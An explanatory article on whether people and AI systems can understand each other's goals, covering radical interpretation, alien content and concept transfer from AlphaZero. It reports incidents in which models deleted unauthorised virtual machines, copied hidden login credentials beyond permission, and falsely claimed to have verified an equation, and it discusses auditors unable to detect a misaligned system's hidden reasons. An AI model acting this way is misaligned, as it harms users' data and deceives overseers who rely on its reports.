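# Whether humans and advanced AI systems can understand each other's goals and reasons

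## What does it mean for people and AI systems to understand each other?

People and artificial intelligence (AI) systems understand each other when each side has a largely correct account of the other's goals and reasons, and each can tell that the other has such an account. The subject draws on the philosophy of mind and language, computer science, and AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Philosophers asked how anyone comes to know another mind long before machines could hold a conversation. The question has become practical because people now assign whole tasks to AI systems in a sentence or two, and a wrong guess about what the other side wants can do damage.

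In February 2026 Nick Davidov, an investor in San Francisco, asked Claude Cowork, a program from the AI company Anthropic that carries out tasks on a user's computer, to organise the files on his wife's desktop. By Davidov's account in The Indian Express' *‘I nearly had a heart attack’*, the program asked permission to delete temporary Microsoft Office files, he agreed, and it then deleted a folder with fifteen years of family photographs. Apple's support staff pointed him to a backup feature, and the files began to load again. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes a screenshot in which the program said its script had run a delete command on "what it thought was a separate empty folder".

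The message describes a program with the right goal and a false belief about one folder. Davidov could have explained the loss in several other ways, none of which fits the message. The program might have misread his goal, taking "organise" to mean "clear out" and the photographs for clutter. It might have known that he wanted the photographs and deleted them anyway because it gave more weight to finishing the job. Or it might have acted for a reason he had not seen, such as a second copy of the folder elsewhere on the disk. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave a diagnosis similar to the one in the message for several deletions by its model GPT-5.6 in July 2026. In his statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the model tries to create a temporary home folder by redefining the setting that names the user's home folder, and deletes the user's actual home folder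 by an "honest mistake".

Other incidents fit the other stories better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on that model, describes a user who authorised the model to delete three named virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The model could not find them where it looked, so it picked three others without asking, killed their running processes and removed working copies of code. The instruction was hard to misread. In another incident, the model edited a research draft to claim that it had computed and verified an equation, although according to OpenAI's summary it knew it had not.

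### Goals, reasons and the machinery behind them

A goal is an outcome that an agent's behaviour is reliably organised to bring about, whether or not the agent is conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which are, roughly, those that favour an action, from motivating reasons, which are those for which someone acts. Normative reasons can more plainly be called "justifying reasons".

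According to the program, its motivating reason for the deletion was that the folder was empty. This did not justify the deletion, because the folder was full of photographs. The photographs were a strong justifying reason to leave the folder alone, but that reason played no part in what happened. Some causes are not reasons of either kind. For example, a failing disk can explain why files vanish without being anyone's reason for removing them. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also requires that the agent take a motivating reason to favour and justify the act. Much of the dispute about AI systems' reasons is about whether a program can take anything to favour an act.

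Claude and GPT-5.6 are large language models, which are layered networks of simple arithmetic units with a very large number of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, the network assigns a probability to each possible next word or word-fragment in a passage of text, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters to make the word that really came next more probable. Developers don't write in rules of grammar or facts about the world. Chai and Railton (2025) point out in *Agency in Humans and AI* that the layers let such a network hold higher-order patterns as well as simple statistical connections, and that these patterns can work much like categories. Developers then train the model further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

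When a model runs, each layer turns its input into long lists of numbers, called internal activations. Interpretability researchers study these computations to work out what they represent and do. Many recent models also write a chain of thought, a text in which they work through a problem before they answer.

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools and run it in a loop, in which the model writes a command, other software executes it and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists file systems and version-control programs among these tools, and warns that a simple instruction like "clean the folder" can hide commands that destroy data. Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree across seven capacities: representing its surroundings and itself, having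 goals, forming expectations about what its options are worth, deciding, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all this without outside control. They write that people still set most of the end goals, while the system has freedom in choosing sub-goals and plans. Davidov set the goal of a tidy desktop, but his loss came from the steps the program chose.

### Three grades of understanding

Understanding another agent can mean being able to predict what it will do, to explain its actions by its goals and beliefs, or to see why the reason it acted on seemed to favour that action.

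Developers can predict a good deal about how an AI system will behave without understanding why it behaves that way. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write a new final reply to each, labelled the results and forecast how often various kinds of misbehaviour would occur in use. When OpenAI tested the method on the older GPT-5.5, comparing simulated with real traffic, the forecasts for misaligned behaviour were off by a median factor of 1.5. Misalignment is a difference between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers or users intend. The team could estimate its frequency by counting, and the count didn't depend on the team's theory of why the model misbehaved.

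For coding tasks, OpenAI attributes most of the trouble to the model's overeagerness to finish the task, combined with a permissive reading of instructions that treats anything not explicitly and unambiguously forbidden as allowed. This explanation is based on goals and beliefs, and it is useful in ways that a frequency is not. For instance, it suggests that users will lose fewer machines if they specify which ones are off limits. The explanation could also be wrong even if the forecasts remained accurate.

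Seeing the point of an action means understanding what could seem good about it, which takes more than predicting the action or explaining it by a goal. In the case of the virtual machines, a person can reconstruct why the substitution might have seemed reasonable, because the user evidently wanted three machines gone, the names might have been out of date, and three machines were there. The person can understand the appeal of that reasoning and still think it a terrible basis for deleting anything. By contrast, the owner of an imaginary program that deletes every folder whose name has an odd number of letters could predict it perfectly and explain each deletion by its goal, but would still have no idea what was supposed to be good about it.

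The grades of understanding do not always come in order. Davidov could explain a deletion afterwards that he had not predicted, and a weak chess player often sees the point of a strong player's move only after it is made. The grades also apply to how well AI systems understand people. A program might learn that users nearly always approve requests to delete temporary files, and so predict the approval, without being able to explain why people keep photographs.

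### What "mutual" adds

Two parties can each be right about the other and still lack mutual understanding. Suppose Davidov had correctly guessed the program's plan and the program had correctly registered that he wanted the photographs, but neither could tell that the other was right. He would still have had reason to back up everything before each step, and the program to ask about every file.

People usually close this gap by checking with each other in conversation. The program did this when it asked Davidov for permission, and the two agreed about temporary Office files. But by his account, the photographs were lost in a botched attempt to rename a folder, which the two had not discussed. More checking also has drawbacks. OpenAI tests its models for needless requests for confirmation, which it counts as a way of avoiding the task. Speed makes misunderstandings harder to correct as well.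 Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that an agent running on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that speed, a user has hardly any time to notice a misunderstanding.

People who study language call the shared background that makes such checking possible "common ground." In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) describes it as the overlap between the speakers' models of the physical, social and mental world, and claims that language models have no stable representation of it. If he is right, a person and a model can appear to agree without a lasting shared basis for the agreement. The claim is better read as a hypothesis, because his paper is an independent draft that argues from how neural networks are built and reports no experiment that measures common ground.

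Understanding a goal also differs from sharing it, and both differ from acting on it. A confidence trickster understands his victim's hopes without sharing them. In one of OpenAI's incidents, a user asked GPT-5.6 to keep a data-processing job running. When the job could not read its files, the model searched hidden stores of login credentials and copied some to another machine. It had identified the user's goal correctly but pursued it in a way the user had not authorised. An agent can also act as someone wishes with no understanding at all. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model when it left those edits in place. That reward favours considerate behaviour whether or not the model understands why the edits matter to the person who made them. Caring about that person for her own sake would be different from both behaving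 considerately and understanding her reasons.

### Interpreting a stranger

Philosophers have developed ways to attribute goals and beliefs to an agent whose inner life is unknown. One is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting and explaining a system's behavior by treating it as if it has beliefs and goals and acts rationally on them. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recount his example of a chess program. An opponent does better to suppose that the program "wants" to protect its queen and "believes" a bishop is under threat than to trace its circuits. The opponent can do this without taking a view on what the program really is.

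The intentional stance takes the meaning of an agent's words for granted, or does without words. Radical interpretation is the harder task of working out what a speaker believes, wants and means with no prior knowledge of any of the three. Donald Davidson developed the idea from a thought experiment by W. V. Quine, in which a rabbit runs past and a speaker of an unknown language says "Gavagai!". The interpreter can't conclude from this alone that the word reports a rabbit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that the sentences a speaker holds true depend on both what his words mean and what he believes. If he thought the animal was a cat, "Gavagai!" might mean that a cat is there.

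Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter must take a speaker to be mostly right and mostly consistent. She assumes that he reasons more or less logically and believes what she would believe in his position. With his beliefs provisionally fixed, she can work out what his words mean, then revise both as evidence comes in. She does this out of necessity rather than kindness, because Davidson holds that behaviour too inconsistent to fit the pattern of reasoning cannot be interpreted.

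Charity allows an interpreter to attribute a mistake when that is the more reasonable guess. When the program wrote about a "separate empty folder", it may have used "empty" as English speakers do and been wrong, or it may have used the word in a sense that covers folders full of pictures and been right. A charitable interpreter considers what information the program had, most likely some lines of text about the folders but not the pictures themselves, and concludes that it used the usual meaning and made an understandable mistake. She is in a weaker position than the linguist who sees the same rabbit as the speaker, because she has to reconstruct what information was available to the program.

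Even when applied perfectly, these rules allow more than one theory of what a speaker means. Quine concluded that there is no fact of the matter about what speakers mean. Davidson thought the rival theories describe the same structure, just as Fahrenheit and Celsius describe the same temperature. He also argued that no language could be completely untranslatable. Different goals can also produce the same behaviour, a similar problem that mathematicians have stated precisely.

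### Do AI systems have goals and reasons at all?

Some philosophers think that language models do not mean anything by what they write, so there is nothing to interpret. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain kinds of intention, and that language models cannot plausibly have the right kinds. Frankish (2024) points out in *What are large language models doing* that people ask questions because they want to know something and believe that the hearer may know it. It is far from obvious that a model's output comes from similar desires or beliefs.

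People easily see minds in machines, which strengthens the doubt. Users of ELIZA, an early and very simple chatbot, credited it with empathy and understanding. Freire and colleagues find no strong evidence that current systems have the intentionality people attribute to them, and they warn that fluent text makes people see a mind much as a chance pattern makes them see a face. When the program's message to Davidov opens with "I need to stop and be honest with you", a reader almost automatically assumes that the program has a conscience.

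The usual reply appeals to patterns in behaviour. Chai and Railton compare a sponge larva, which swims toward light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to settle, with a grain of sand that the current happens to carry along the same path. The movements might match, but only the larva's are best explained as organised around a task. One can test for the difference by introducing an obstacle. When GPT-5.6 could not find the machines it was supposed to delete, it found others, and when it could not read its files, it looked for credentials. Even a complete list of the arithmetic operations inside the model would not make it clear that these different actions were directed at the same end. Describing the model as having a goal does make this clear, and it helps us predict how the model will respond to the next obstacle. Such a pattern is enough for the model to have a goal, if a goal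 is defined as an outcome that behaviour is reliably organised to bring about.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine language models' internal representations and their dispositions to act. They argue that the models meet key conditions set by each of several theories of what it is to represent something. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) consider the view that models only pass on human content, as printing presses do. They defend this view against the objection that models write new sentences, because new text can inherit its meaning from old text. They then raise a harder problem for the view, which is that models sometimes seem to refer to something new.

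The appeal to patterns works better for goals than for motivating reasons. Imagine two programs that both delete the photographs while renaming a folder. One does so because its activations carry the information that the folder is empty. The other clears the destination before every rename, whatever is in it. Only the first deleted the folder for the reason given in the message, but an observer who saw only this incident could not have told the programs apart. More trials might distinguish them, and so might examining their internals, though Freire and colleagues caution that finding information in a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. Better evidence comes from changing the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Freire and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small model, trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, developed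 an internal representation of the board, and changing that representation changed the model's behaviour.

It is also unclear whose goals the patterns reveal. A person's aims carry over, more or less, from one conversation to the next, but a language model can answer from several incompatible points of view depending on the prompt. Murray Shanahan and colleagues, as reported by Freire and colleagues, suggest understanding its dialogue as role-play. On that reading, the careful assistant that asked about the temporary files and the contrite one that reported the loss are roles the model played, and a user who understood one role perfectly might still be wrong about what the model would do in another.

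## Could an AI system have thoughts that no human could grasp?

Suppose people in a town are dying younger than they used to and nobody can work out why. Researchers give an AI system all the data they have, including medical records, weather reports, court rulings, social media posts and GPS records of traffic. The system finds a factor that seems to explain the deaths, and gives as examples some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high air pressure. If the factor is a disease that no doctor has noticed before, the researchers only need a new name for it. But it may not fit any category people use, such as disease or violence, and then the researchers would struggle even to tell what sort of thing they were looking for.

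*AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever, 2024) introduces alien content, a thought or meaning that can't be expressed in present human language. If such content exists, an AI system could correctly state its reason for a recommendation, and the people responsible for the system still wouldn't know what the reason was. Donald Davidson, who developed the theory of radical interpretation, thought there was a limit to how alien another speaker's thoughts could be.

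### Davidson's argument against untranslatable languages

Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued against the popular idea that different cultures or periods might have unrelated conceptual schemes, or ways of dividing up the world. He ties conceptual schemes to languages. If one language can be translated into another, their speakers may share a scheme, so a radically different scheme would have to show up as a language we could not translate. The failure could be total, meaning we could translate no significant range of its sentences, or partial.

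A quick argument against total failure of interpretation is that any evidence that we cannot interpret some activity is equally evidence that the activity isn't speech. If a box makes noises that correlate with nothing, most people will conclude that it is broken, not that it is expressing thoughts they can't grasp. Davidson accepted the argument's conclusion but wanted to reach it by reasoning. He thought the quick argument merely made it true by definition, by including "translatable into a familiar language" in the meaning of "language".

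He starts from the connection between speech and belief. Someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright must intend to represent herself as believing it. Speech therefore requires many finely distinguished beliefs and intentions, and it is hard to see how we could attribute these to a creature without translating its words. An observer who can't translate any of the words therefore lacks most of the grounds for thinking that anyone is speaking.

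An intermediary would not help us recognize a language we cannot translate. Suppose we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian. Davidson asks how we would know that a Saturnian was translating. If he told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had translated him correctly. Developers face a similar doubt when they ask one AI model to explain another's output.

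Davidson then looks for a way to test whether something is a language without mentioning translation. Some philosophers had suggested that a language organises the world, or our experience of it. But one can only organise something that has parts. A person can organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, but can't organise the closet itself while leaving those alone. A language that organises the world must therefore pick out things in it, and if those are things we recognise, we can translate much of the language.

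Others had suggested that a language or theory fits the evidence. Davidson replies that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true, so an alien scheme would be one that is largely true but untranslatable. He denies that we understand truth well enough, apart from translation, to make sense of this. Here he relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for every sentence *s* of that language, a statement of the form

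*s* is true if and only if *p*,

where *p* is *s* itself if the language is English, and otherwise a translation of *s* into English. For example, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. With an untranslatable sentence, nobody can fill in the right-hand side, and Davidson thinks we then have no grip on what its truth would amount to.

Davidson illustrates partial failure of translation with two kinds of sailing boat, the ketch and the yawl, which differ in the position of one mast. If a ketch sails past and a friend calls it a yawl, he may have misjudged the mast's position or he may use the word differently. His interpreter decides which by relying on everything else they agree about. The more they agree on, the more precisely she can describe the difference, but no evidence forces her to attribute it to his concepts rather than his beliefs. Davidson concludes that nobody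 could have grounds for calling another person's concepts radically unlike her own. He also rejects the conclusion that all speakers share one conceptual scheme, because if we can't make sense of schemes being different, we can't make sense of their being the same either.

This argument doesn't rule out the unknown factor behind the deaths. Davidson allows that one language may contain a predicate with no match in another, as long as enough of the surrounding language translates to make the gap intelligible. The researchers have no concept of the factor, but they understand what a hospital patient is and what it means for deaths to rise.

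The argument also concerns what people could recognise as language. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998) explains that an interpreter gives content to a speaker's words by finding a common cause, something in their surroundings that both of them respond to. A rabbit is a good example. But no human may respond to a pattern spread across patients, birds and air pressure, which would leave the interpreter without a starting point. On Davidson's view, she would then have no reason to describe the system's outputs as language, even though the system would keep producing them and people might keep acting on them.

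### Martians and cats

In 1987, Timothy Williamson challenged Davidson with a thought experiment that Mantykoski describes and tries to answer in *Untranslatable Languages* (2006). Cats can probably think some simple thoughts, but their brains cannot cope with complex numbers. Humans happen to be the most intelligent creatures around, but others might surpass them. There could be Martians whose thoughts are as inaccessible to us as ours are to cats, and we would not understand most of the language they used to express them. In Williamson's story, the Martians also speak English, and they tell us that only their "more jejune expressions" have English equivalents.

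The Martians' English offers an answer to Davidson's question of how we would recognise the rest of what they say as language. If their statements in English keep turning out to be true, we have some reason to believe their claim that they also talk about things English can't express. Williamson then poses a dilemma. If a truth must be something humans could understand, then what is true depends on the abilities of one species, which Davidson did not want. Avoiding that dependence would require every speaker of any language to be potentially able to understand every truth.

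Mantykoski accepts the second of these and argues that the word "potentially" makes it harmless. The Martians might have a language like ours but with more difficult concepts. The comparison with cats would then fail, because Davidson held that creatures without language have no thoughts that could be true or false. Martians would differ from us only in degree, not in kind as cats do. All language users are rational, in Mantykoski's terms, though their intelligence varies widely. Many English speakers could never follow a research article on quantum chromodynamics, a difficult branch of particle physics, but technical terms such as "Hausdorff space", from mathematics, are still part of English. The Martians could add their own terms to English by describing and defining them. We could learn the enlarged language in principle, even if most of it proved too hard in practice.

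The argument depends heavily on the claim about cats, which Mantykoski adopts from Davidson without defending. Anyone who thinks a cat at a mousehole has a true belief about where the mouse is will find the line between differences of kind and differences of degree less clear.

Humans could also understand Martians with different senses. Mantykoski imagines a colour-blind community with one word, "gred", for everything red or green. Its members can't see the difference between the two colours, but they would come to accept that it exists after watching other people find strawberries in a field with surprising ease.

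Williamson may instead have meant that the Martians have something as far beyond language as language is beyond purring. Mantykoski calls this a "superlanguage" and denies that it is a language, because it would not be a way of stating truths and nobody could learn it by working out when its sentences are true. Davidson's claim was about languages, so a superlanguage would not refute it. This leaves open what the Martians would be doing with their superlanguage.

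### What "in principle" is worth to an overseer

Both replies defend Davidson's theory of truth, but they concede that an overseer may be unable to understand the system, which is what she most needs to do. Suppose the system studying the deaths recommends draining a reservoir, and a health official must decide by Friday. If Mantykoski's first reply is correct, the official could in principle learn the concept behind the recommendation, but doing so might take more years than she has left or more memory than a human brain has. Mantykoski describes such limits as philosophically uninteresting. That may be fair in a dispute about the nature of truth, but these limits would keep the official from understanding the recommendation before she has to act on it. If the system works in a superlanguage, she learns only that its workings shouldn't be called "language", and she must still decide whether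 to drain the reservoir.

Even a successful translation might not help the official. A short essay, *Thomas Nagel’s view that Davidson is an idealist*, points out that a child's language can express truths that the child cannot yet conceive, and suggests that adults may be in the same position. The system might define its factor in ten thousand clauses of plain English, and the official could understand each clause but still not understand the factor.

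Still, whether a concept is learnable in principle matters in practice. If it is, time spent on definitions and training might help, and not everyone has to learn it. People rely on physicists without understanding quantum chromodynamics because physicists check each other's work. One competent person on the official's staff might be enough. This arrangement fails if the only competent users of the concept are AI systems.

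As in the strawberry example, a weaker check is possible without anyone having the concept. The official could withhold the death rates of some other towns and ask the system to predict them from the factor. If it did well, she would know that the factor tracks something real, just as the colour-blind community knows that there is something about strawberries. But she would understand the system only in the sense that she could rely on its predictions. She still wouldn't know what else would happen if the city drained the reservoir, or whether the system recommended draining it in order to save lives.

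### The talking lion

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, takes the remark to be about what Wittgenstein called a form of life, the shared activities and responses that words depend on for their meaning. Wittgenstein did not mean that the lion is too clever for us or that his words lack translations. Someone could match the lion's sentences with his behaviour and sort them into human categories, but on Fenoglio's reading she would be projecting those categories from outside.

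The remark rests on Wittgenstein's view that the meaning of an expression lies in its use in activities such as warning, ordering and joking, in which people can correct each other. To show why correction matters, he imagines someone who writes "S" in a diary every time a certain private sensation returns. Nobody else can check the entries, and the writer can compare them only with the impression that this is the same sensation again. Because nothing distinguishes using "S" correctly from merely seeming to, Wittgenstein concludes that "S" has no meaning. Fenoglio extends this reasoning to arithmetic, arguing that a machine can produce correct sums without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires a practice in which others can challenge and correct the result.

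Fenoglio thinks that the point about the lion holds for language models "with even greater force". A model writes human sentences but has no stake in the conversation, and nobody can hold it to what it writes. People decide whether an output is correct and answer for what happens when someone acts on it, and an output that no one reads counts for nothing. Fenoglio thinks this would stay true however capable the models became, though more fluent models would make it easier to forget.

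A talking lion would express a life that we do not share, but on Fenoglio's view a model has no such life, so its sentences contain nothing that a human reader could miss. His argument is therefore a poor reason to believe that machines have thoughts humans can't grasp. It is closer to the view that a model's outputs have only the meaning people give them.

Fenoglio's view is also hard to test. He says that no behaviour could show that a system takes part in a practice in the required sense, because taking part depends on its position among people who hold each other to account. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system that position. But GPT-5.6 did not need such a position to copy login credentials to keep a job running. Fenoglio wants alignment work to concentrate on constraining systems within human institutions, and people doing that work will need to know what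 the systems' behaviour is organised to bring about.

The example of a talking lion raises a harder problem for seeing the point of an action than for predicting it. A zookeeper who could predict the lion perfectly might still find nothing attractive in what it described as a good way to spend an afternoon.

Cappelen and Dever are fairly optimistic about understanding the lion, which seems to them a lot like us in many of the ways that matter. Pets are closer still, since they share some of our social life, while the living ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris* has no goals that a person could easily recognise. AI systems are less like us than a lion is in some respects and more like us in others. Cappelen and Dever think it plausible that, unlike a lion, they lack desires, fears and direct control of a body. But people built them to tell ducks from other things and malignant tumours from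 benign ones, and they do this with networks that loosely resemble those in brains. Cappelen and Dever call them "fundamentally different, but not alien". They had classifiers and early language models in mind. Programs that run commands and look for ways around obstacles also have goals, which makes them more like us.

### Does training on human writing settle the matter?

Unlike lions or Martians, language models learned from an enormous amount of human text, which is a good reason to expect them to share many of our concepts. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) extends the point to other machine learning and argues that people show the machine what they mean whichever method they use. They teach it by pointing when they show it labelled objects, and they steer it towards the label they expect when they correct its answers. Even when they let it find categories by itself, they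 have chosen data whose divisions make sense to them.

But pointing can be ambiguous. As the same paper acknowledges, Quine's "Gavagai" could mean the rabbit, its ears or its whiskers. Labels show a machine which answers people want for a set of examples, but many different categories can produce the same answers. A reward gives it even less information, because a developer can score a result without having any concept of how the machine got there. In the case of the deaths, people chose the data and asked the question, but nobody supplied the category.

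*The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding and Large Language Models* raises a different doubt, about what text can teach. People interpret words in a context that includes the world they live in, while a model computes numerical relationships between pieces of text, which the paper calls "co-text". This difference doesn't prove that a model can't arrive at the same concepts, and philosophers disagree about whether it can. *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language* (2026) defends the intermediate position that models do language without understanding it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are, so better test scores are unlikely to end them.

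Machines can also develop signals without any human text. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes artificial agents that start with no language and develop a code because a task rewards them for coordinating. The code is consistent and an observer can decode it, whatever goes on inside each agent. This is some evidence that codes made by machines need not be private. However, the researchers chose the task, so they had a good idea of what the signals might be about.

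It is therefore reasonable to assume by default that a language model discussing birthdays or tumours shares our concepts of them. There is less reason to assume this about categories that a system forms while optimising for a score, on subjects where people have no settled categories.

### Alien meanings in plain English

Cappelen and Dever argue that even when an AI system produces fluent English, its words may not have their English meanings. For example, the builders of a credit-scoring system that prints "Lucie is high risk" want this output to mean that Lucie is high risk. Whether it does depends on what gives the system's outputs meaning. Metasemantics, the study of what makes words mean what they do, offers several answers for human speech, including the speaker's intentions, the conventions of a community and the chain of past uses that connects a name with its bearer.

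These answers may not fit an AI system. If words get their meanings from speakers' intentions and the system has none, its words must get their meanings from something else, perhaps its programmers' intentions. Cappelen and Dever also consider GPT-3, an early language model trained largely on web pages from an archive called Common Crawl. What GPT-3 meant by "snow is white" might depend on how the archive extracted and stored text. Or its sentences might be neither true nor false, and instead express something more like a constraint on probabilities.

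Davidson had noticed that the same problem can arise with people. He imagines himself as Minister of Scientific Language, ordering someone to stop talking about emotions and thoughts and to talk about physiological states instead. The man adopts the new words, but the minister can't tell whether he is using them to express the old concepts, so their shared vocabulary doesn't establish that they share concepts.

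Cappelen and Dever describe possibilities here and offer no evidence that GPT-3 or any other model really used English in this way. They do hold that anyone who attributes an alien meaning has to explain why it is a meaning. Suppose someone says that his pet rock is telling us it's snowing, because in rocks the position of quartz crystals determines meaning. He has explained nothing, since the crystals have no connection with what meanings do, such as separating the situations in which a claim is true from those in which it is false. By that standard, the ordinary reading of "Lucie is high risk" has an initial advantage if the people given that label do tend to default.

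The unknown factor behind the deaths is a mild case because it is at least a category, which people might learn from examples of what does and doesn't fall under it. Cappelen and Dever's harder case is an AI system that makes maps and is free to improve its own methods. It could adopt an unfamiliar geometry, merge distances with dates and political relations, and let the meaning of each symbol depend on all the others. Eventually nobody would recognise the results as maps or be able to translate them into anything that looked like a representation.

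Here the two philosophers depart from Davidson, whose method of interpretation requires a speaker with beliefs and desires. The map-maker may have neither. Even a system that clearly had both might sort things by distinctions that match none of ours. Because people made the system to satisfy their own desires, the interpreter can start from what they wanted it for, an advantage she wouldn't have with a Martian.

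### Bridging and integration

If an AI system's thought can't be translated, people can look for a thought of their own that comes close enough, which Cappelen and Dever call bridging. People already do this in ordinary life, where two speakers rarely associate exactly the same idea with a name but still understand each other. Sometimes the two thoughts share only part of their content, as when a description of a painting conveys some of what the painting shows.

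When alien content is neither similar to ours nor overlaps with it, we can ask what job it does and look for something that does the same job for us. For example, "ouch" expresses pain, while "I am in pain" describes it. Someone whose language contained only descriptions could interpret every "ouch" as "I am in pain" and understand a good deal, though not everything. Cappelen and Dever apply this method to an imaginary AI system that guides the global economy. They suppose that each of its outputs stands for a set of probabilities over strategies in certain games that it plays against itself and other systems. These sets of probabilities count as the meanings of its outputs because they make the best sense of the system's function and how well it performs it.

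A bridge between a machine's concept and a human one can fail where it is most needed. If the factor behind the deaths coincides with pollution in nine towns out of ten, an official who reads "pollution" in a summary will be wrong about the tenth town and won't know which one it is. Anyone who relies on a bridge should test it on unusual cases, where the two concepts are most likely to differ.

Integration means acquiring the alien concept and using it oneself. People can try to learn it from examples, as chess grandmasters have done with concepts from the game-playing program AlphaZero. They can also defer to those who already have it. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech, but they still mean elms when they say "elm" because they defer to experts on what the word refers to.

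Cappelen and Dever distinguish two ways of deferring to an AI system. In the first, we define a new word, "gloobish", as "has the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes". This is easy but teaches us almost nothing, just as someone who knows no Greek would learn nothing about Homer by defining "iliadic" as whatever the first words of the *Iliad* mean. In the second, which they call metasemantic deference, we let the system's use determine which property "gloobish" stands for. The word would then mean that property, without any reference to red lights, and the alien concept would be part of our language.

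It isn't clear that people can borrow an AI system's words by deferring to it. Deferring to someone may require thinking that they know more about the subject, and an AI system may not know anything. The ways people borrow words from each other may also not work with an alien language. If meanings in the system's language come from causal contact among its users, people might pick them up just by interacting with the system for a while. But if they depend on conventions of trust and truthfulness, the system may be incapable of taking part in them, and it could be impossible for people to join the language's users.

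Deference creates another problem when the expert user of a concept is the system that people are trying to check. Suppose an auditor wants to check whether a medical system flags only gloobish patients. If "gloobish" means whatever makes the red light flash, the answer is yes no matter whom the system flags. If the word stands for a definite property, the system could make a mistake, but the auditor couldn't detect it because she has only the system's verdicts to go on. She is no better off than the diarist with the sign "S". A misaligned system could flag patients for a different reason, and she would still record them as gloobish.

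Someone who defers to a botanist about elms can ask another botanist. Similarly, the auditor could compare the system with one that learned from different data, although two systems with similar training may share a mistake. She could also check whether the flag was useful by measuring something she understands without the concept, such as whether flagged patients become ill more often. To find out why the system raised the flag, she would have to look at the system's internal computations or learn the concept herself.

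### Injury, harm and the right to an explanation

Cappelen and Dever apply their account to existential risk, the risk that AI might cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Their example is Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. They argue that we can build exactly this law into a system only if the system shares our concepts of injury and harm. They conclude that we have to settle whether AI systems have alien content before we can even think about alignment.

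This goes too far, because developers can train a system to behave well without settling what its concepts are, as OpenAI did when it rewarded GPT-5.3-Codex for leaving a simulated user's edits alone. But a system might avoid hurting people in every test while using a concept that only partly overlaps with "injury", and then cause harm in situations unlike the tests. If its concept covered broken bones but not slow poisoning, developers who had only seen good behaviour would not know to check for poisoning. Cappelen and Dever are therefore right that the content of the concept matters for safety, even if work on alignment can start without knowing it.

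They also do not think that alien content would make the First Law hopeless. People could check whether the system's nearest concept gets its meaning from facts about human flourishing, and compare its role with the role that the difference between a flourishing and a wretched life plays for us. This is more a research programme than a procedure. Nobody could carry it out on a trained network without a way to establish what gives the network's concepts their meaning, and philosophers have not agreed on what gives human words their meaning.

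The other application is to explainable AI, the effort to build systems that come with explanations of their decisions that people can follow. European Union data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. Cappelen and Dever say that most work on such explanations assumes that a system's outputs have the same kinds of content as human statements. If Lucie's bank turned her down because of an alien category, it could tell her that she spends money like people who default. That explanation would be a bridge, and it might be wrong in her case. The bank could instead tell her that she has the feature the system detects, which would be accurate but would give her no way to argue that the system had made a mistake.

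## Can people learn concepts that a machine discovered?

Lucie could more easily challenge her bank if somebody there could learn the system's category and apply it without the system. The best evidence that people can do this comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for ideas that seemed to be missing from human play, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

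AlphaZero learned chess without studying human games. Even so, an earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from its internal activations. A machine can therefore develop some of the same concepts as people without learning them from us, which gives some hope that people can learn its other concepts.

### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

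AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search procedure that explores how the game might continue. For any position, the search records the continuation AlphaZero preferred and others it rated lower. Schut and colleagues find concepts by comparing the preferred continuation with the lower-rated ones.

At each position along a continuation, one can treat a layer's activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. Suppose AlphaZero preferred a plan because it gave White's pieces more freedom. Then the activations along the preferred continuation should lie further in the "freedom" direction than those along a rejected one. If *a*ₜ stands for the activations *t* moves into the preferred continuation, and *b*ₜ for those at the same point in the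 rejected one, the researchers look for a direction *v* such that

*v* · *a*ₜ ≥ *v* · *b*ₜ for every *t* up to the end of the continuation.

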